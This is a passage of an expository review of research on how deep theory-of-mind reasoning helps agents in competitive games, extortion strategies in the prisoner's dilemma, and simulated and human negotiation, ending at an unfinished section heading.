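In rock-paper-scissors, a ToM1 agent outscores a ToM0 opponent if its learning speed is above 0.1. When both learn fast, it wins almost every round, because a fast-learning ToM0 agent bases its prediction entirely on the last throw it saw. A slow learner is harder to beat because its beliefs drift towards treating all three throws as equally likely, and its choice then depends on small differences that its opponent can't see.

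ToM2 agents do almost as well against ToM1 opponents. But a ToM3 agent averages more than 0.5 only against an opponent that doesn't learn at all and so throws the same thing every time, and even a ToM0 agent can beat that opponent. A fast-learning ToM3 agent loses on average to a slow-learning ToM2 opponent. At the fourth order, depth no longer decides the outcome, and the faster learner tends to win.

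The elemental version produced a similar pattern. The lizard-Spock version reduced the advantage of theory of mind, as de Weerd and colleagues had predicted. An agent that expects paper can play either scissors or lizard, so an opponent who knows what it expects still can't be sure what it will play.

Limited Bidding requires planning, but deeper theory of mind has diminishing returns there too. A ToM1 agent beats a ToM0 opponent on average at any learning speed above 0.08. ToM2 agents score 0.13 less against ToM1 opponents, and reliably beat them only at learning speeds above 0.12. A ToM3 agent averages more than 0.1 only when its ToM2 opponent doesn't learn.

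De Weerd and colleagues also tried wider gaps in depth between the agents and report that the deeper agent performed similarly. If so, an agent several orders deeper than its opponent gains little more than an agent one order deeper, at least in games like these.

The pattern also held in an earlier study, *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors* by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in which agents chose each throw with a probability equal to its chance of winning, making them harder to predict. First- and second-order agents still clearly beat agents one order lower, but a ToM3 agent playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors never averaged as much as 0.3, even in the most favourable conditions.

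### Depth or memory?

Each extra order gives an agent another set of beliefs to store, so deeper agents also have more memory, and their advantage may come from that memory. De Weerd and Verheij tested this in Limited Bidding in *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind*. They gave a ToM0 agent enough extra memory to remember which token it had last played in each situation and to keep separate expectations for each case. By their count, this agent stores about 830 items, compared with 678 for a ToM2 agent.

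The ToM2 agent still won, but narrowly. The high-memory agent averaged −0.20, on a scale where −3 is the worst possible result. The ToM2 agent was at a disadvantage, because it assumes its opponents work the way it does, and the high-memory agent worked differently. De Weerd and Verheij add that 50 games may have been too few for the high-memory agent to use what it stored.

In additional experiments with rock-paper-scissors, however, de Weerd and colleagues found that remembering more of an opponent's past behaviour seems to help more than modelling her mind. So even the first two orders of theory of mind are not always the best use of an agent's resources.

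### Why the third order adds so little

ToM3 agents might beat ToM2 agents only narrowly in rock-paper-scissors because the game has too few actions. A ToM3 agent makes four predictions about its opponent, one for each order from zero to three, and with only three throws, at least two must be the same. The elemental version tests this explanation because its five actions allow four different predictions. ToM3 agents did better there against opponents that don't learn, but they still beat ToM2 opponents only narrowly, so a shortage of actions can't be the main cause.

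Another possible cause is the agent's assumption that its opponent learns at the same speed it does. Errors in this assumption could grow as an agent nests more models. If they mattered, agents would do best when the two learning speeds matched. This was true in Limited Bidding, and for ToM1 agents in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, matching speeds made no visible difference to ToM1 agents, and the results for ToM2 agents looked similar. Since the third order of theory of mind adds little in that game too, this error probably isn't the main cause either.

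De Weerd and colleagues favour the explanation that a ToM2 opponent keeps changing the level at which it plays. Suppose Ben is now a ToM3 agent and Anna a ToM2 agent. Both start by playing like ToM0 agents and notice that their first-order predictions are coming true. They gain confidence in these predictions and start to play like ToM1 agents. Their second-order predictions then come true, so both move up again and play like ToM2 agents.

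At this point Anna can't model Ben, who is playing like a ToM2 agent, so all her predictions fail and she falls back to playing like a ToM0 agent. Ben can beat that by playing like a ToM1 agent. But Anna's second-order model describes that kind of opponent, so whenever he does this, she recognises it and moves back up, abandoning the strategy he had adjusted to.

The same rules suggest why the break comes at the third order and not earlier. If Anna were a ToM1 agent, she would also fall back to ToM0 play once her predictions failed, and Ben would beat her by playing like a ToM1 agent. But she would have no model of an opponent who plays that way, so she would have no reason to change. An agent needs at least second-order theory of mind to recognise the strategy that exploits its fallback.

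De Weerd and Verheij, who had already described this cycle in Limited Bidding, say it only partly explains the limit, which also depends on how the agents work. Ben assumes that Anna has a fixed confidence of 0.8 in her reasoning, but her confidence keeps rising and falling. An agent that tracked these changes might predict when she was about to switch, and a third order of theory of mind might then help more. The simulations therefore show a limit for agents that adjust only after an opponent has changed, and it may not hold for every deep reasoner.

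### Telling the orders apart

Ben would have less difficulty if he could see at once which order Anna was using. The Mod game, which is like rock-paper-scissors with more choices, helps show why he can't. Each player picks a number from 1 to 24 and earns a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower. The numbers form a circle, so 1 beats 24.

Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge, in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, had people play the two-player version against Groningen agents. In a pilot study, ToM0 and ToM1 agents behaved the same way against people. For example, if the agent has just played 7 and the person has won with 8, a ToM0 agent expects 8 again and plays 9. A ToM1 agent reasons that the person expects another 7 and will play 8, so it also plays 9.

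The next two orders also coincide if the agents rely mainly on the last round. A ToM2 agent reasons that the person expects a 9 and will play 10, so it plays 11. A ToM3 agent assumes the person reasons one step further, but it makes the same prediction and also plays 11. After any round that its opponent wins, a ToM3 agent's third-order prediction is the same as its second-order one. If both are right, the agent credits the second order. This happens regardless of the number of actions, which may partly explain why adding actions helped so little.

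In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated the game to study how deeply people reason when they play it many times. They had groups of five agents with the same theory-of-mind order and random learning speeds play 100 rounds. They replaced 9% of the agents' choices with random ones because people in the original experiment had let a computer choose for them that often.

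People's choices in that experiment were spread fairly evenly over the 24 numbers, but from one round to the next they usually chose a number between 0 and 4 higher than their last one, and seldom one between 7 and 21 higher. They also tended to move by the same amount each time.

Groups of ToM0 agents were much more regular than this, since each agent went one above the most popular number of the previous round. ToM1 agents moved up by one or two and kept switching between the two, which people tend not to do. ToM2 agents moved up by up to three, and ToM3 agents by up to four. Like people, both types usually kept their increase the same from one round to the next. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that people who play repeatedly may reason more deeply than the average of 1.5 steps in Camerer and colleagues' games suggests.

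This comparison is based on the shapes of a few histograms, and even the deepest agents varied less than people did. It also can't show whether greater depth helps an agent, because all the agents in a group had the same order of theory of mind, so none had a depth advantage to exploit.

Veltman and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because it recorded who won. Sixteen students played two blocks of 20 rounds against each agent. In a typical block, the ToM1 agent won no rounds, the ToM2 agent three and the ToM3 agent two. So third-order theory of mind gave the agents no advantage over second-order against people, which fits the simulations.

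The students, however, seem to have gained from going deeper. Against the ToM3 agent, a statistical comparison of strategies classified about 23% of them as third-order and 21% as fourth-order, and those using higher orders tended to score better. The students knew their opponent's order, except when it changed at random, so they avoided the problem that defeats a ToM3 agent in the simulations.

But sixteen people is a small sample, and the estimates of their depth may be too high. The screen showed the numbers in a circle, which may have led the students to think about the size of each move instead of the numbers. Veltman and colleagues point out that someone who merely expects the opponent to repeat the last move behaves much like someone using first-order reasoning about numbers.

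*HARBOR* (2025), a study of language models bidding against each other in auctions, adds a little support for diminishing returns. One bidder's profit rate rose from 23.45% to 26.18% when it could see its rivals' true preferences, a condition labelled first-order theory of mind in the study. Second-order theory of mind did not always raise profits. But in that test all the bidders were inferring each other's beliefs, which made the bidding more aggressive, so the result doesn't isolate how much a second order would help a single bidder.

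### A limit on outguessing

The Groningen agents outguess their opponents but do not try to mislead them. Each agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given its prediction of the opponent's action. In Limited Bidding it also looks ahead to the remaining rounds, but evaluates them using its current beliefs. It never considers how its next move will change what the opponent expects. Unlike Alon and colleagues' DoM(1) sender, a Groningen agent of any order will not accept a loss now to give its opponent a belief that raises the agent's payoff later.

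These games would also be a poor place to look for the benefits of misleading. A player who predicts the opponent perfectly can win every round of the three rock-paper-scissors games and four of the five rounds of Limited Bidding, the most that the rules allow. In Limited Bidding, the player does this by playing the 1 against the opponent's 5 and one token higher in every other round, which works whatever order the opponent plays the tokens in. Planting a false belief could help only by making the opponent easier to predict.

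Reasoning more than two steps deep could stop helping an agent outguess its opponent but still help it deceive one. A ToM3 agent has trouble with a ToM2 opponent because the opponent keeps changing strategy when its predictions fail. A deceiver might avoid this by letting some of the opponent's predictions come true. In rock-paper-scissors, the deceiver would lose as much in each round it gave away as it could win back in another. In a game with unequal stakes, it could lose the low-stakes rounds to keep the opponent confident and then exploit the opponent in the high-stakes ones. The Groningen simulations don't test this, because their agents can't make such plans.

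Alon and colleagues' shopping game does have agents that plan to mislead, and the benefits of greater depth shrank at about the same point. But the reasons differ, since the DoM(2) seller was cautious, whereas a ToM2 agent is hard to follow. This is also evidence from only one game. De Weerd and colleagues limit their claim to strict competition and suggest that even fourth-order theory of mind may help in negotiation.

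## The case that judging the opponent's depth matters more than depth

Unlike a Groningen agent, a level-k player always reasons to the same depth, so it shows what depth is worth on its own.

Suppose level 0 always throws rock, and each higher level best responds to the level below it. Level 1 then throws paper, level 2 scissors, level 3 rock, and level 4 paper. Level 1 beats level 0 and level 2 beats level 1, but level 2 loses to level 0 because rock beats scissors. Level 3 ties with level 0, and level 4 beats level 0.

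The result depends only on the gap between the two levels, and it repeats every three levels. With five actions in a ring, as in the elemental version of the game, most gaps give ties.

| Levels ahead of the opponent | Three actions | Five actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | Win |
| 2 | Loss | Tie |
| 3 | Tie | Tie |
| 4 | Win | Loss |
| 5 | Loss | Tie |
| 6 | Tie | Win |

With 24 actions, as in the Mod game, a player wins when it is one level ahead of its opponent, loses when it is 23 levels ahead, and ties at every gap in between. With more actions, a player that reasons too deeply is less likely to lose, but no more likely to win.

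So a fixed depth doesn't make a player strong or weak. A deeper player gains only if it also works out how deep its opponent goes and plays one level above that. Suppose a player at rock-paper-scissors picks the right level with probability q, and is equally likely to tie or lose when it picks wrongly. Its average score per round is then

q − (1 − q)/2

Picking at random makes q one third and the score zero, while being right 60% of the time gives a score of 0.4. Levels 1 to 3 already include all three throws, so a player that can reason to level 3 only needs to choose better in this game and never needs to go deeper.

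### Reading depth from play

Yoshida and colleagues worked out how a player could estimate an opponent's depth from its moves. They used a stag hunt, a game in which each of two hunters can catch a rabbit alone but needs the other's help to catch a stag, which is worth more. In their simulations, the hunters start at one end of a line of 16 squares, with the rabbit on square 4 and the stag on square 12. First-order hunters, who ignore their partner's goals, mostly end up at the rabbit. Higher-order hunters head for the stag, expecting their partner to cooperate.

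An observer who knows how each order plays can treat all orders as equally likely at first and apply Bayes' rule after every move, as the receiver in the ultimatum game does with types of sender. Suppose, for illustration, that a fourth-order hunter who is past the rabbit keeps going towards the stag 60% of the time, and a first-order hunter 30% of the time. Each such move doubles the odds of fourth order over first order, so after five of them fourth order is 32 times as likely. But the walk from square 1 to square 4 leads towards both animals, so it is almost no evidence of the hunter's order. In the simulations, a hunter's order became clear only after about 60 moves.

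A player who estimates that its partner is using order k should use order k+1. Each player has an upper limit on the orders it can attribute to its partner. When Yoshida and colleagues paired a player whose limit was 4 with one whose limit was 3, both had correctly estimated the other's order after about 20 moves.

They also had six people hunt in a maze with a computer partner. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it, and a stag was worth 20 points to each hunter. Both hunters also got a point for each of the fifteen turns left unused. Catching a rabbit on turn 5 therefore gave the catcher 20 points and the partner 10, while catching the stag on turn 8 gave each of them 27. A person who went for the stag with a partner who only wanted rabbits could easily end up with only 10 points.

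One computer partner played at the first order and the other at the fifth. A model in which people kept re-estimating their partner's order fitted their moves better than any model in which they stuck to one order. In the example Yoshida and colleagues show, the person plays one order above each partner. But the study had only six participants, and none of them had any reason to go beyond the sixth order.

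Estimating depth this way is ambiguous because an unsophisticated hunter who cares about a partner's payoff can behave exactly like a selfish hunter who reasons deeply. To tell them apart, an observer has to see whether the hunter changes strategy after learning more about the partner. The model also assumes that the opponent always reasons at the same depth, and Yoshida and colleagues say that modelling deception would require representing how the opponent revises its own strategy. Their method therefore shows how to choose the right depth against an opponent, but not how to mislead one.

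### Seeing strategy where there is none

When a shopper walks away, a rug seller who has learned to expect bluffs waits for her to come back. If she never liked the rug, she won't return, and he is over-mentalising, which means attributing more depth or hidden intention to someone than they have.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated this mistake in the repeated ultimatum game in *Between prudence and paranoia*, and reported a fuller set of simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*. They added a DoM(2) receiver, which knows that a DoM(1) sender may pose as a random one, and gave receivers a minimum acceptable share of either 0 or 0.35.

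The extra depth helps the receiver against a DoM(1) sender. A DoM(2) receiver that would accept anything pretends to have the higher minimum and refuses low offers, which persuades a sender with a threshold of 0.5 to improve them. The sender still gets more than the receiver, because it never has to offer more than 0.4, but its lead is smaller than against a DoM(0) receiver.

The same receiver does worse than a DoM(0) receiver against senders that model nobody. It needs five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the DoM(0) receiver, because it suspects that the randomness is a disguise.

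The DoM(2) receiver makes its more damaging mistake against the simple threshold sender, which opens by offering almost nothing. A DoM(0) receiver identifies this sender at once and refuses until the offers are good. But the DoM(2) receiver considers only DoM(1) senders and random ones. A DoM(1) sender would have opened higher, so the receiver decides the offers are random and accepts them. Because it stops refusing, the offers never rise, and it never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

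In rounded numbers, a receiver that refuses for six rounds and then accepts half in each of the other six collects 3 units. A receiver that accepts 0.1 in the first round collects at most 1.2 over all twelve rounds, because this sender never offers more than the receiver has already accepted.

"Paranoia" is an odd name for this second mistake, because the receiver has decided that there is no intention behind the offers, when in fact the sender is trying to keep as much as it can. Alon and colleagues themselves call this a form of helplessness. Paranoia better describes the receiver's slowness to trust a random sender, which also cost it money in earlier simulations they include in an appendix.

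They then made the non-random senders much more erratic by raising the softmax temperature from 0.01 to 1. The DoM(2) receiver now mistook a random sender for a clumsy DoM(1) sender instead of a cunning one. They conclude that behaviour that is ambiguous and looks intentional is both necessary for over-mentalising and enough to explain it, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two temperatures. The link to clinical paranoia is still a hypothesis, which they propose testing by having people play against computer senders of different depths. They predict that more paranoid people will treat simple senders as sophisticated.

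### Yielding to an agent that models nobody

Over-mentalising is a failure to model the opponent correctly, but an agent can model its opponent perfectly and still get the lower payoff, as the game of Chicken shows. Anna and Ben drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In each cell, Anna's payoff comes first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
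| **Anna goes straight** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Anna never swerves and Ben knows it. His best response is to swerve, so he gets 1 and she gets 5. If he had no model of her and tossed a coin instead, he would average −4.5 and she would average −2.5. His accurate model therefore helps them both, but it helps Anna more.

Ben gains nothing by reasoning further, because changing what Anna believes about him wouldn't change how she drives. Anna doesn't need to model him. She does well if the people she meets can predict her, and badly if they can't or are as stubborn as she is.

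Anna exploits Ben without misleading him, because her commitment is real and everything he believes is true. If she only pretended that she would never swerve, and Ben believed her, she would get the same payoff by misleading him.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a subtler form of commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When the game repeats indefinitely, one player can force the other to accept an unequal split.

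Suppose Anna decides that her surplus, the amount by which her average score exceeds 1, will be three times Ben's. She only has to remember the previous round and cooperate with the probabilities in this table.

| Previous round | Anna's points | Ben's points | Her surplus minus three times his | Chance that she cooperates next | Change in her cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
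| Only Anna cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and compares what Anna has just done with her chance of cooperating next. It always equals the surplus column divided by 26. Over a long game, the rises and falls in her cooperation have to cancel out, because it can't go above 1 or below 0. The surplus column must then average zero too, so her surplus ends up three times his, however he plays. (Press and Dyson prove this with the determinant of a matrix, but this shorter argument reaches the same result.)

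If Ben always defects, he and Anna both average 1 point a round. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and Anna 3.73. He can raise his own score only by raising hers much more. Basing his moves on the last thousand rounds won't help him. Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent with a short memory, any long-memory strategy gives the same scores as some short-memory one.

Press and Dyson use "theory of mind" in a narrow sense. Ben has one if he thinks that Anna, the extortioner, has a strategy of her own and might change it in response to what he does. A player without one simply adjusts his play to improve his own score, and in their numerical experiments such a player always ended up giving the extortioner her maximum score. If Ben has a theory of mind, he can also defect, lowering both their scores, until Anna offers better terms.

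Whether Ben should refuse to yield depends on what kind of agent Anna is. Refusing for 100 rounds costs him about 91 points compared with yielding. If she then gives in and they both cooperate from then on, he gains about 1.09 points a round over yielding and recovers his losses after 84 more rounds. But if she has fixed her strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", he never recovers them. In that case, Ben's theory of mind helps him most if he uses it to recognize that refusing won't change her strategy, and so yields.

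An extortioner has to judge whether her opponent has a theory of mind. Press and Dyson advise her to leave her strategy running if he doesn't, but to stay and watch for signs of refusal if he does.

### When people give in

People often refuse to cooperate with extortioners. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against computer programs, without telling them what they were facing. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, using a similar method to make sure they never averaged more than their partner. The students cooperated 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. The extortioners outscored the people they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners.

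In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students. They told half the students that the opponent was a computer, and extended the game to 500 rounds for half of each group. Extortion earned more than generosity only when people knew they were facing a computer and played 500 rounds. In that condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. People's cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

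This fits the idea that people resist an opponent who might relent and yield to one who won't. It doesn't prove it, because people may also care less about fairness when playing a machine, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Knowing that the opponent was a computer wasn't enough in the 60-round game, so people also seem to need time to learn that cooperating earns them more.

Human extortioners have trouble staying committed unless they gain from it. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, the attempts made cooperation collapse. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the prospect of a €10 bonus kept extortioners from softening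 when their partners withheld cooperation. Without the bonus, extortion would have earned them less than generosity earned others.

### Keeping the shallower models

Defenders of depth can reply that the level-k player and the DoM(2) receiver fail because they can no longer reason as shallower agents do. A DoM(2) receiver that still considered the simple threshold sender a possible opponent could recognise it and start refusing its offers. More generally, an agent that keeps every model up to its own depth can do whatever a shallower agent can. If choosing between the models had no downside, extra depth would never make its predictions worse.

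Agents that judge their opponent's depth exist and do well. De Weerd and colleagues' agents shift their confidence to whichever order of theory of mind has been predicting correctly. Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder, which won the first rock-paper-scissors programming competition, similarly checks whether simple guessing, second-guessing or triple-guessing is working best against the current opponent, as *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* explains. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* counts six ways to use any method of prediction. Three come from predicting the opponent's throw and shifting the response around the rock-paper-scissors cycle, and three from doing the same with the prediction the opponent might be making about you. The program needs only this short list of options and a record of how well each would have done.

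Alon and colleagues suggest two remedies for over-mentalising. A deep agent could assume that its potential partners are a mixture of all the levels below its own, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, or it could reduce its depth once it learns that its partner isn't trying to deceive it.

Choosing between models takes time, and the game may end before the choice helps. Identifying a simulated hunter's order took 60 moves, five times the length of the ultimatum game, although a single offer may reveal more than a single step along a line. A longer list of models also leads to more mistakes. Yoshida and colleagues found that their estimates became less certain as they added higher orders, because neighbouring orders behave almost alike. This did little harm in their stag hunt, since opponents that behave alike call for the same response. Every extra model also takes computing power. In his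 2026 summary, Alon still lists matching an agent's depth to its opponent as an unsolved problem, and calls the cognitive hierarchy computationally demanding. In a short game, a simple agent that happens to suit its opponent can therefore do better than a deeper one that is still identifying its opponent's type.

Keeping the shallower models doesn't help Ben in Chicken, either. His model of Anna is already correct, and his skill at modeling people makes it safe for her to refuse to swerve.

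Still, good judgement can't entirely replace depth. Yoshida and colleagues' players can't recognise anyone above their limit, just as the DoM(0) receiver can't recognise a disguised DoM(1) sender.

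## Whether the advantage carries over to negotiation

In bargaining, both players can gain, whereas in most of the games so far one player's gain was the other's loss. Suppose a shopper wants a small rug for her hallway, and the seller has one that nobody else has wanted. She knows he is watching her, so she lingers by the small rugs. He stops showing her the large ones, and they soon agree on a price. She used the way he reads her behaviour to influence him, and he benefited too.

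An agent with deeper theory of mind that does well in a negotiation may have deceived its partner, or it may just have made its own wishes clear. The Groningen group's negotiating agents can do either. Those of first order and above consider how an offer will change their partner's beliefs before they make it, which the rock-paper-scissors agents never do.

### What an offer gives away

In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) use Colored Trails, a board game that other researchers designed to study how people and programs make decisions. Two players start on the centre tile of a five-by-five board, where each tile has one of five colours, assigned at random. Each player gets four random chips and a private goal tile, one of the 12 that are at least three steps from the centre. To move onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of that tile's colour.

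A player earns 100 points for each step towards the goal, 500 more for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. The players take turns proposing a new division of the eight chips. The other player can accept, make a counteroffer, or withdraw, in which case both keep the chips they started with. Each player loses 1 point per round. Since the players usually need different colours, a trade can help both, but they also compete for spare chips.

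De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij use an example position to show how offers reveal goals in *Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information*, an earlier version of the study. The scores below follow the 2015 rules. Anna's goal is three steps away, and she holds three grey chips and a black one. Ben holds three white chips and a grey one. Anna can take two steps with her own chips and score 300 points, 200 for the steps and 100 for the two grey chips left over. To reach her goal, which would earn her at least 800 points, she needs either a grey, a black and a white chip, or a grey and two whites.

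Ben opens by offering his grey chip for Anna's black one. Anna would lose points by accepting, but she can use the offer to infer which tile is his goal. He wouldn't propose a trade that left him no better off, so she rules out every tile that the trade wouldn't help him with. For some of the other tiles, the trade would gain him only 50 points when he could have asked for something better, so she considers those unlikely. That leaves three likely tiles, all of which he could reach with her black chip.

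If Ben's goal is either of two of these tiles, both players can finish when he takes a grey, a black and a white chip and Anna takes a grey and two whites. If his goal is the remaining tile, he can finish with two greys and two whites, and Anna has to use the black chip herself. So no single offer is sure to suit both players. A ToM1 agent in Anna's place can work this out, and it then picks the offer with the best prospects.

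A ToM2 agent also considers that Ben is studying her offers in the same way. She could ask for two greys and two whites, leaving him the black chip. He might refuse, but he would see that she can do without the black chip, and he could make a counteroffer that works for both.

Anna could also try to mislead Ben. If she proposes a division in which she keeps the black chip, he may conclude that she values it highly and offer more to get it. If he needs just a grey, a black and a white chip, he can give her two whites for the black one and still finish. Anna would then reach her goal with two chips to spare and score 900, compared with 850 under her honest offer. The bluff would add 50 points to the 550 she already gains from the honest deal, but Ben may withdraw if he thinks she will never part with the black chip. Bluffing could earn many more points on a board where both players needed the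 same scarce colour.

### When the deeper agent gets the smaller share

De Weerd and colleagues simulated every pairing of ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2 agents at many combinations of learning speeds. Each pair played ten runs of 1,000 games, with a new board every time, after 200 practice games. The researchers left out boards on which either player could reach the goal without trading, and measured how much each agent gained over its starting score.

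A ToM0 agent doesn't consider that its partner has a goal. It estimates an offer's chance of success from how often the partner has accepted offers that moved the same number of chips each way. If the partner has accepted 220 out of 250 offers of two chips for one, a ToM0 agent in Anna's position would expect an offer of two greys for a white to succeed 88% of the time, for an expected gain of 440 points. Asking for two whites in return for one grey would gain the agent 600 points if the partner accepted, so the agent would make that offer instead if it put the chance of success above 73%.

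During a negotiation, the agent lowers these estimates when its partner refuses an offer or makes a different one. A slow learner lowers them only a little, and an agent with a learning speed of zero repeats the same offer until its partner gives in.

| Pairing | Who gains more | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| ToM0 with ToM0 | The slower learner | Over 400 points at best, but a loss if neither side learns |
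| ToM1 with ToM0 | ToM0 | No higher than for two ToM0 agents |
| ToM1 with ToM1 | Usually the slower learner | Highest when both learn fast, though each does better by learning more slowly |
| ToM2 with ToM0 | ToM0 | The same as for ToM1 with ToM0 |
| ToM2 with ToM1 | ToM2 | Depends mostly on how fast the ToM1 agent learns |
| ToM2 with ToM2 | About equal | Highest at the learning speed that also suits each agent best |

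Two ToM0 agents can negotiate surprisingly well. When both have a learning speed of about 0.2, they reach their best joint result in an average of 4.4 turns. But each would gain more by learning more slowly, unless its partner never gives way. If neither gives way, the negotiation fails and both end up worse off than if they had not negotiated. This is closer to the game of chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison De Weerd and colleagues make, because an agent whose partner never gives way does better by giving way itself.

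A ToM1 agent does give way. It works out what its partner wants and adjusts its offers accordingly, so a ToM0 partner has no reason to make concessions. The ToM0 agent does best with a learning speed of zero, and it takes most of the gain. The ToM1 agent saves the negotiation but, like Ben when he swerves for Anna, accepts a small share because it prefers that to none.

First-order reasoning also helps little with the first offer, because the agent hasn't yet seen anything from which to infer its partner's goal. A ToM1 agent with a learning speed of 0.4 or less withdraws without making an offer when it has to open against a ToM0 agent. It assumes that its partner learns as slowly as it does and will hold out, so it expects to lose more than it gains by negotiating.

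Adding a second order of theory of mind makes no visible difference against a ToM0 partner. A ToM0 agent doesn't reason about why someone has made an offer, so a ToM2 agent can neither inform nor mislead it about its own goal. Alon and colleagues' formula implies the same limit, but in negotiation the agent two orders deeper ends up with less.

### What the second order adds

A ToM2 agent gets the larger share against a ToM1 partner, whichever opens and however fast they learn. The ToM1 agent infers its partner's goals from offers, and the ToM2 agent accounts for this and can choose which clues to give. In the position above, one offer would let Ben rule out five of Anna's possible goals, and another would let him rule out only two.

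The ToM2 agent can benefit without an accurate model of its partner. It too assumes that its partner learns at the same speed as it does, but it does no better against a ToM1 agent when this is true. Its advantage is therefore more robust than that of the DoM(1) sender in the ultimatum game, which relied on a perfect model of its victim.

Contrary to De Weerd and colleagues' prediction, joint scores did not rise with the order of either agent. The best joint result for two ToM2 agents is lower than the best for two ToM0 agents, partly because ToM2 agents negotiate for longer. They often begin with offers they expect their partner to refuse, to get a useful counteroffer. Second-order reasoning does improve stability. When two ToM0 or two ToM1 agents each try to increase their own share, the total shrinks, whereas for two ToM2 agents the learning speed that brings the largest share also brings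 the largest total.

The simulations don't isolate the effect of nested reasoning, however, because each extra order also makes an agent look one more round ahead, as de Weerd and colleagues explain in the earlier version of the study. Some of the ToM2 agent's advantage may come from this longer planning horizon, as with the DoM(1) sender.

### Negotiations with a single offer

First-order reasoning helps much more when players know each other's goals and there is only one round. A ToM1 proposer can then work out how much it can ask for without making the responder worse off, and the responder cannot hold out for a better offer. Second-order reasoning adds nothing to this unless there are more than two players.

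De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij added a third player in *The effectiveness of higher-order theory of mind in negotiations*. Two proposers made simultaneous offers to a responder, who accepted the better one or refused both. ToM1 proposers outscored ToM0 proposers regardless of the rival's order, and ToM2 proposers outscored ToM1 proposers if the rival used theory of mind. Third-order theory of mind brought no further gain, but a ToM4 proposer did better than lower-order proposers when its rival could use second-order theory of mind.

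A proposer can't mislead its rival within such a round, because the rival chooses its own offer before seeing the proposer's. Second-order theory of mind does help the proposer outguess the rival. The responder's score also rises when the proposers use theory of mind, probably because they have to offer her more to win the deal.

The fourth-order result only weakly supports the group's suggestion that great depth may help in negotiation. Oddly, the benefit disappears at the third order and returns at the fourth. De Weerd and colleagues call the result surprising but don't explain it. Their 2015 paper mentions another single-shot study, which found no advantage above the second order. The simulations with alternating offers can't settle the question because none of their agents went beyond the second order.

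How much theory of mind helps also depends on how well past negotiations predict the next one. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, varied this predictability in repeated one-shot games. In highly predictable environments, agents gained little from theory of mind. When the environment had more observable features that changed over time, agents without theory of mind had more trouble predicting the others, and agents with it scored higher.

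A likely reason is that a ToM0 agent relies on what its partners have accepted before, which is a less useful guide when the circumstances keep changing. An agent that can put itself in its partner's place can work out what the partner wants on a board it has never seen. This advantage comes from prediction and doesn't require deception.

### People negotiating with the agents

For her master's thesis at Groningen, *Negotiating with Incomplete Information*, Broers (2014) had 27 students, most of whom had studied artificial intelligence, play a simplified version of Colored Trails. They knew that their partner, "Alex", was a computer that tried to maximise its own score, but not that it was a ToM0 agent in eight games, a ToM1 agent in another eight and a ToM2 agent in the rest. The order of these blocks varied between students.

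Each negotiation allowed at most six offers, with a minute to decide on each. A player who reached the goal scored 100 points plus 5 for each spare chip. A player who fell short scored 50 points minus 10 for each missing step. The averages below include both the games that the students opened and those that the agent opened.

| Alex's order | Student's average score per game | Alex's average score per game |
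|---|---|---|
| ToM0 | 69 | 64 |
| ToM1 | 55 | 61 |
| ToM2 | 66 | 65 |

For comparison, a student who withdrew from every game would have averaged 44. The students clearly gained from negotiating, and the deepest agent didn't exploit them. They did worst against the ToM1 agent, and Broers suggests this may be because the agent tried to manipulate them. Broers found no significant difference between the students' scores and the ToM0 agent's, but de Weerd and colleagues report that the students scored significantly higher.

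Comparisons between the three agents are less reliable, because each agent had its own set of eight boards. *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge, 2015) reports that negotiations with the ToM2 agent came closest to the point where neither player could have scored more without the other scoring less. Yet the players' combined score was about 131 with the ToM2 agent and 133 with the ToM0 agent. Some boards may have allowed higher combined scores than others.

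The students' scores also depended on who made the first offer. They scored 22 points more against the ToM0 agent, and 11 more against the ToM1 agent, when the agent made the first offer than when they did. Against the ToM2 agent, they scored 11 points more when they made the first offer. The ToM2 agent's first offers would have given it 104 points on average, compared with 89 for each of the other two agents.

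### Did a deeper partner draw out deeper reasoning?

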